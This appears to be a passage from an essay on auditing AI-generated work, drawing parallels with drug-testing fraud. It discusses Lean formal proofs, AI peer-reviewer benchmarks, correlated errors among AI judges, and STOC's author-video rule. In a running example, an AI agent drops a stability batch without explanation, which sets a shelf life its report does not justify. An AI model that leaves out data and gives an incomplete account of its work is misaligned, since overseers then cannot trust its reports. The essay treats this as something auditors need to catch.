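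Some academic conferences already treat authors this way. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI, but its *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and makes them responsible for the submission. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026. Its organisers now allow it if authors disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

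### Which audit skills last

An inspector who learned in 2005 to look for altered sample weights and redrawn baselines could still use that knowledge twenty years later, but AI models and the mistakes they make change within months.

Even models on sale at the same time can behave very differently. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, gave three leading models the same one-sentence instruction to review astrophysics papers containing planted errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. With longer instructions, Gemini's score rose to 37.3 percent. Someone who studied one of these models would have learned little about the others, or about how the same model behaved with different instructions. The companies will eventually withdraw these versions,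 and nobody will then be able to repeat the test exactly.

The methods of falsifying drug tests changed too, as analysts found new ways to disguise trial injections. But investigators could expose them all by asking how many tests the laboratory had run and which ones it had reported. Someone auditing an AI agent can ask the same about its runs, trace each reported number to its source and find out who could have edited the log. These skills should remain useful as models change, as should knowledge of the subject, such as what stability data normally look like. Knowing the common faults of this year's models, or the best instructions for a checking tool, may be of little use next year.

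If much of an auditor's knowledge expires quickly, a well-taught beginner could catch up with a senior colleague, though probably not completely. A shortage of experienced auditors would then limit the number of good audits less than predicted.

Baker's success in India owed a lot to his knowledge of chemistry and his suspicion of plants that reported almost no failures. Both would have remained useful after a new version of the laboratory software came out.

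Guidance can also go out of date. Part 11's requirement to keep an audit trail still makes sense almost thirty years later, but a list of one model's typical mistakes could be obsolete before the regulator finished reviewing comments on the draft. Late guidance would therefore do more harm in AI than it did in drug testing if it covered particular models, and about the same if it covered records.

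### Work that a computer can check exactly

An investigator who doubts a drug test can sometimes have the laboratory repeat it, as happened at Sun Pharma. Some AI-generated work allows an even better check, and some allows hardly any:

| Work | How to check it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematical proof | A computer checks every step | The formal statement may not match the intended question |
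| Analysis with saved code and data | Run the code again | The data may be false or the method unsuitable |
| Summary of published research | Read the sources | The agent may have missed important ones |
| Long-range forecast | Wait for the outcome | A bad forecast may come true by luck |

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

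On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, which is far more than anyone could read. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds:

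1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had carefully vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy, which malicious code in the original could not have affected.

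The checking was also fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, see a log of how they found the proof, or know about any discarded attempts. Discarded attempts matter a great deal in a statistical analysis, but they don't affect whether a proof is valid.

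A proof checker such as Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is 3 or more. A careless Lean version might cover all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean would still accept it as a properly written statement.

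If the Lean statement of a theorem is false, the mistake will come to light because nobody can prove it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the main result.

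The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to trust because experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem, but the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases.

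With exact checking, experts therefore need to examine only the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. In fields where AI can formalise the work, a few experts could audit a lot of it, and the predicted shortage of auditors might never appear. Most documents and analyses can't be checked this way. A computer could check the arithmetic behind the 25-month shelf life, but not whether the agent was right to leave out batch 4.

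### More work than people can read

OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each of the 722 papers, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). That comes to about 2,200 hours. A specialist who needed 40 hours per paper would take about 29,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work, to check them all. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

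Conferences are also struggling with the number of submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that ICLR, a large AI conference, has 60,000 for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

Random sampling can estimate how often work is wrong, no matter how much there is. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them seriously wrong, and an auditor checks 1,000 at random. The auditor should find about ten bad ones, which would give an estimated error rate of 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent. A sample of 1,000 would give almost the same precision for ten million reports.

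But the auditor in this example would miss about 990 bad reports. The estimate could help a regulator decide whether to trust the company, or help the company notice that a new model was worse than the old one, but it would be little help to a patient whose dose depended on one of the missed reports.

Drug inspectors never found every false record either. They treated each one they found as a reason to doubt the others from the same plant. AI auditors may be able to do this more precisely, because a model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of reports. If an auditor finds a report in which the agent dropped a batch without explanation, they can search every log for the same action. This works well for errors that leave a recognisable pattern, but the sample and the search could both miss an unusual mistake in an important report. When a single error could be very dangerous, someone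 or something has to check every report.

### AI systems as auditors

AI systems can read every report, and recent tests suggest that they find many errors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, ranging from subtle slips to blatant contradictions. They tested 12 reviewing systems. The two that found the most were GPT-5.5 with long instructions and Skepthical, which the researchers had built themselves from several companies' models. These are the percentages of errors they found:

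| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47 | 18 | 53 | 58 |
| Numbers | 80 | 80 | 91 | 91 |
| Mathematics | 74 | 76 | 78 | 91 |
| General | 82 | 73 | 84 | 84 |
| All | 71 | 61 | 77 | 81 |

Both systems were weakest at detecting when a paper misrepresented a source it cited. This is worrying because auditors of AI-generated work spend much of their time checking whether sources support claims. Skepthical did better than the others on astrophysics citations because its software forced it to retrieve the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have retrieved them but never did.

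For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the problems they reported in unaltered papers were clearly false alarms. Their mathematical objections were wrong much more often, with 30 percent of those from the leading systems false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. An earlier test, *To Err Is Human* (2025), found that 83 percent of the mistakes one AI checker reported were real, but that it caught only 60 percent of 90 planted errors.

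These detection rates may be too high. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, AI models planted the errors and also made most of the judgments about whether the reviewers had found them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that AI may tend to plant the kinds of error that AI reviewers notice.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of real papers from *Nature* and related journals. Their combined measure covered whether a criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for each paper's best human reviewer. However, AI reviewers had trouble keeping track of long papers with several supplementary files, which is a serious limitation for using them on long logs.

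*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a similar verdict from a survey of participants at a large AI conference. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, but said the AI reviews missed points that a person would probably have caught.

#### Shared errors

AI auditors tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 percent of their criticisms, compared with 3 percent for pairs of human reviewers.

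Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information extra AI judges add. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, their votes are worth roughly this many independent judges:

> *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Ten judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.206 were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, because their errors were about as closely correlated as those of three Google models.

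The judges in that study chose the better of two answers, which is a different task from searching for errors. But suppose the same correlation applied to two auditors that each miss 25 percent of errors. If they were independent, both would miss about 6 percent (0.25 × 0.25). With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 17 percent:

> 0.25² + 0.56 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.17

Adding weaker models to the leading ones provided more independent information. The mixed group's majority vote was the most accurate on one of two sets of test questions, but the three leading models did slightly better alone on the other. Using a different kind of AI judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions. A human expert is probably a better second auditor than another AI model,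 even if the expert is less accurate overall, because the expert is more likely to notice something different.

#### Preference for AI writing

AI auditors may also be too generous to work written by AI. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to score 32 short research proposals without telling them who had written each one. Human reviewers gave human and AI proposals almost the same average score, about 3.5 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 each scored the AI proposals nearly a point higher than the human ones. Only eight of the proposals were by people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

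*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes models' preference for their own output as real but small, and largely a matter of style. In one of those studies, eight of 20 AI judges favoured their own work and nine marked it down. If style matters more than which model wrote the text, an AI auditor from a different company might have much the same preference for AI writing.

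Labels can push scores the other way. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) changed only the statement about AI use on 150 conference papers. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done all the work. Authors who expect this may be tempted to hide how much they used AI. These biases should matter less when an auditor checks whether a number matches its source than when it scores the whole report.

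#### How much human work remains

Imperfect AI auditors could still save a lot of time. Suppose one checks all 100,000 reports in the earlier example and flags 75 percent of the 1,000 bad ones and 5 percent of the sound ones. It would flag 750 bad reports and 4,950 sound ones. At two hours per report, a person would need 11,400 hours to check the 5,700 flagged reports, compared with 200,000 hours to check all of them.

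In this example, the AI auditor would reduce the work by 94 percent but miss 250 bad reports. About six full-time people would still have to examine the flagged reports for a year, and others would have to sample the unflagged ones to find out what the AI was missing. If AI auditors perform this well in practice, agencies will need far fewer people than the earlier estimates implied, but those people will need experience, because a beginner may not recognise when a confident objection from the AI is wrong.

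### Whether anyone understands the work

A drug inspector can ask the analyst who ran a test what happened. The analyst may lie, but usually knows the answer. The person who submits AI-generated work may not know how the AI agent reached the result, or even understand the result.

STOC's organisers said AI had made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. To test authors' understanding directly, they required a video of at least one human author explaining the paper for the 2027 conference. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for 20 to 30 minutes on the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone.

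STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, despite a new limit of five per author. If every video lasted 25 minutes, watching them all once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours each if the 99 committee members split the work. Checking the proofs would take far longer.

A video is a limited test of understanding, because authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, and could rehearse an explanation they barely understand. Understanding a result also doesn't make it correct. An author might explain a false theorem well, or struggle to explain a proof that Lean has verified. STOC describes the new rules as experiments, and its decisions are not due until February 2027.

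The rule is still useful because a correct result that nobody understands is hard to build on or apply safely. In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. Lean is a very good authority for a mathematical proof, but for a drug specification or a shelf life, the company needs someone who can tell when the agent has answered the wrong question or left something out, which Purolea's owner could not do.

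An auditor could improve on STOC's video by asking questions. Someone who approved the 24-month shelf life could prepare a fluent talk from the agent's report alone. Unless they had also opened the log, they would find it much harder to say why the agent removed batch 4, or what the shelf life would have been with that batch included.
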